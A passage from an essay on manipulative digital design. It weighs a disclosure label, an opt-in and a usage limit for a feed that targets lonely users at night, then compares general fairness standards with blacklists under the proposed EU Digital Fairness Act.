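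The disclosure label appears at midnight and reads, "We show you more posts now because you tend to keep scrolling when you seem lonely." Average scrolling time falls to 1.8 hours. The opt-in asks people during the day whether they want the night-time feed and honestly explains how it works. Of the 50,000 users, 10,000 accept and still scroll for two hours, while the rest get an ordinary feed and stop after half an hour. The usage limit closes the feed for everyone after half an hour but does not change the ranking software.

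| Fix | Total scrolling after midnight | Complaint it removes | Complaint that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure label | 90,000 hours | "You never told me." | "You know I find it hard to stop, and you still serve me more." |
| Opt-in | 40,000 hours | "You never asked me." | "You are still making money from my loneliness" (from some of the 10,000) |
| Usage limit | 25,000 hours | "You kept me up half the night." | "You never told me or asked me, and you still target me when I'm lonely." |

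A reviewer who tests only for hidden influence would approve the feed once it had the label. This would be a mistake, because the main complaint is not about secrecy. The label might even make things worse for someone who reads it, feels ashamed and keeps scrolling.

A reviewer who applies only the agency view would prefer the opt-in because it gives people a real decision about the night as a whole, which the endless feed never asked them to make. But the timing and wording of the request matter. If the company asked at one in the morning, it would be seeking consent when people find it hardest to refuse. If it asked "Turn on a better night-time feed?", it would get more acceptances by telling people less.

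On the harm view, the usage limit looks best if less scrolling means more sleep. But the limit also shuts out a nurse on a night shift who enjoys the feed during her break, and she may reasonably object that the company has decided for her. If people can dismiss the limit with one tap, she has no complaint, but it may do little for anyone else. A limit that users set during the day would be better, since it would stop them at night while leaving the decision to them.

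The reviewer with several tests would reject each of these fixes on its own. Checking for exploitation would also lead to a simpler change that none of the three includes, which is to stop the ranking software from using signs of loneliness to decide when to serve gripping posts. The company could then offer honest opt-ins and limits to everyone. Xu and colleagues make the useful point that systems that respond to vulnerability should avoid diagnosing people or permanently classifying them. The company might still let its software detect distress to suggest a break, provided it did not keep a list of lonely users for the advertising team.

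A reviewer who uses a single test would not necessarily approve the wrong fix. One who holds the reasoning view would also reject the label, because users who want to sleep still act against their better judgement. That reviewer might accept the opt-in for someone who considered it at lunchtime and would be glad the next morning that they had stayed up. The reviewer with several tests could still object that the company shouldn't profit from that person's loneliness.

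I think the first reviewer has the better case here, as long as the user can easily change the setting. -- 

The objection to profiting from loneliness is stronger for people who opt in to the feature and regret it every morning. The company could ask users whether they feel this way to find out how many do, and could ask them again whether they want to keep the feature.

### General standards and lists

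The main advantage of a general standard is that it covers tactics nobody has listed. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, used this argument to oppose having a Digital Fairness Act at all. It said EU consumer law is based on principles and can adapt to new challenges without constant revision, and that existing rules already address manipulative design, false urgency and addictive features.

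Domínguez de Olazábal agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but points out that the practices spread anyway. Under a general standard, regulators must prove unfairness case by case, and a company with good lawyers can dispute each step. With a blacklist, an official only needs to show, for example, that a shop said stock was low when it wasn't. A designer can also check the list before launch without predicting how a court would rule.

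Sunstein would start with a list of the worst practices and prohibit those, for a related reason. He thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, but that a general legal right would risk being vague and covering too much. A moral theory that finds one wrong-making feature in all manipulation could support the same policy, because legislators who knew what that feature was might still doubt that inspectors and courts could identify it reliably.

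A company can get around a list of banned designs by replacing a banned countdown timer with a slightly different one. Xu and colleagues argue that lists of vulnerable groups are also hard to complete and that their categories overlap. They describe a 78-year-old who lives alone with heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If there are different rules for the old, the ill and the isolated, it is unclear which should apply, and always choosing the strictest would place the most restrictions on the people with the most needs.

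The proposed Digital Fairness Act tries to combine the benefits of a general clause with those of a blacklist. It would keep the general clause and let the Commission add to the digital blacklist without new legislation. Sibony and colleagues welcome this power and would extend it to the rest of the blacklist, since unfair practices also occur offline. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog warns that EU legislators cannot delegate decisions about the essential elements of a law, and that a new outright ban might be such an element.

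The Commission would also need a reason for each addition. Suppose it considered banning companion apps from pleading with users who say goodbye. If the reason were that the plea is false, the ban should not apply to an app that says only "You're leaving already?" If the reason were pressure, the ban should cover that message when the app repeats it five times. If the reason were that the company profits from lonely people, officials would also have to examine how the company makes its money.
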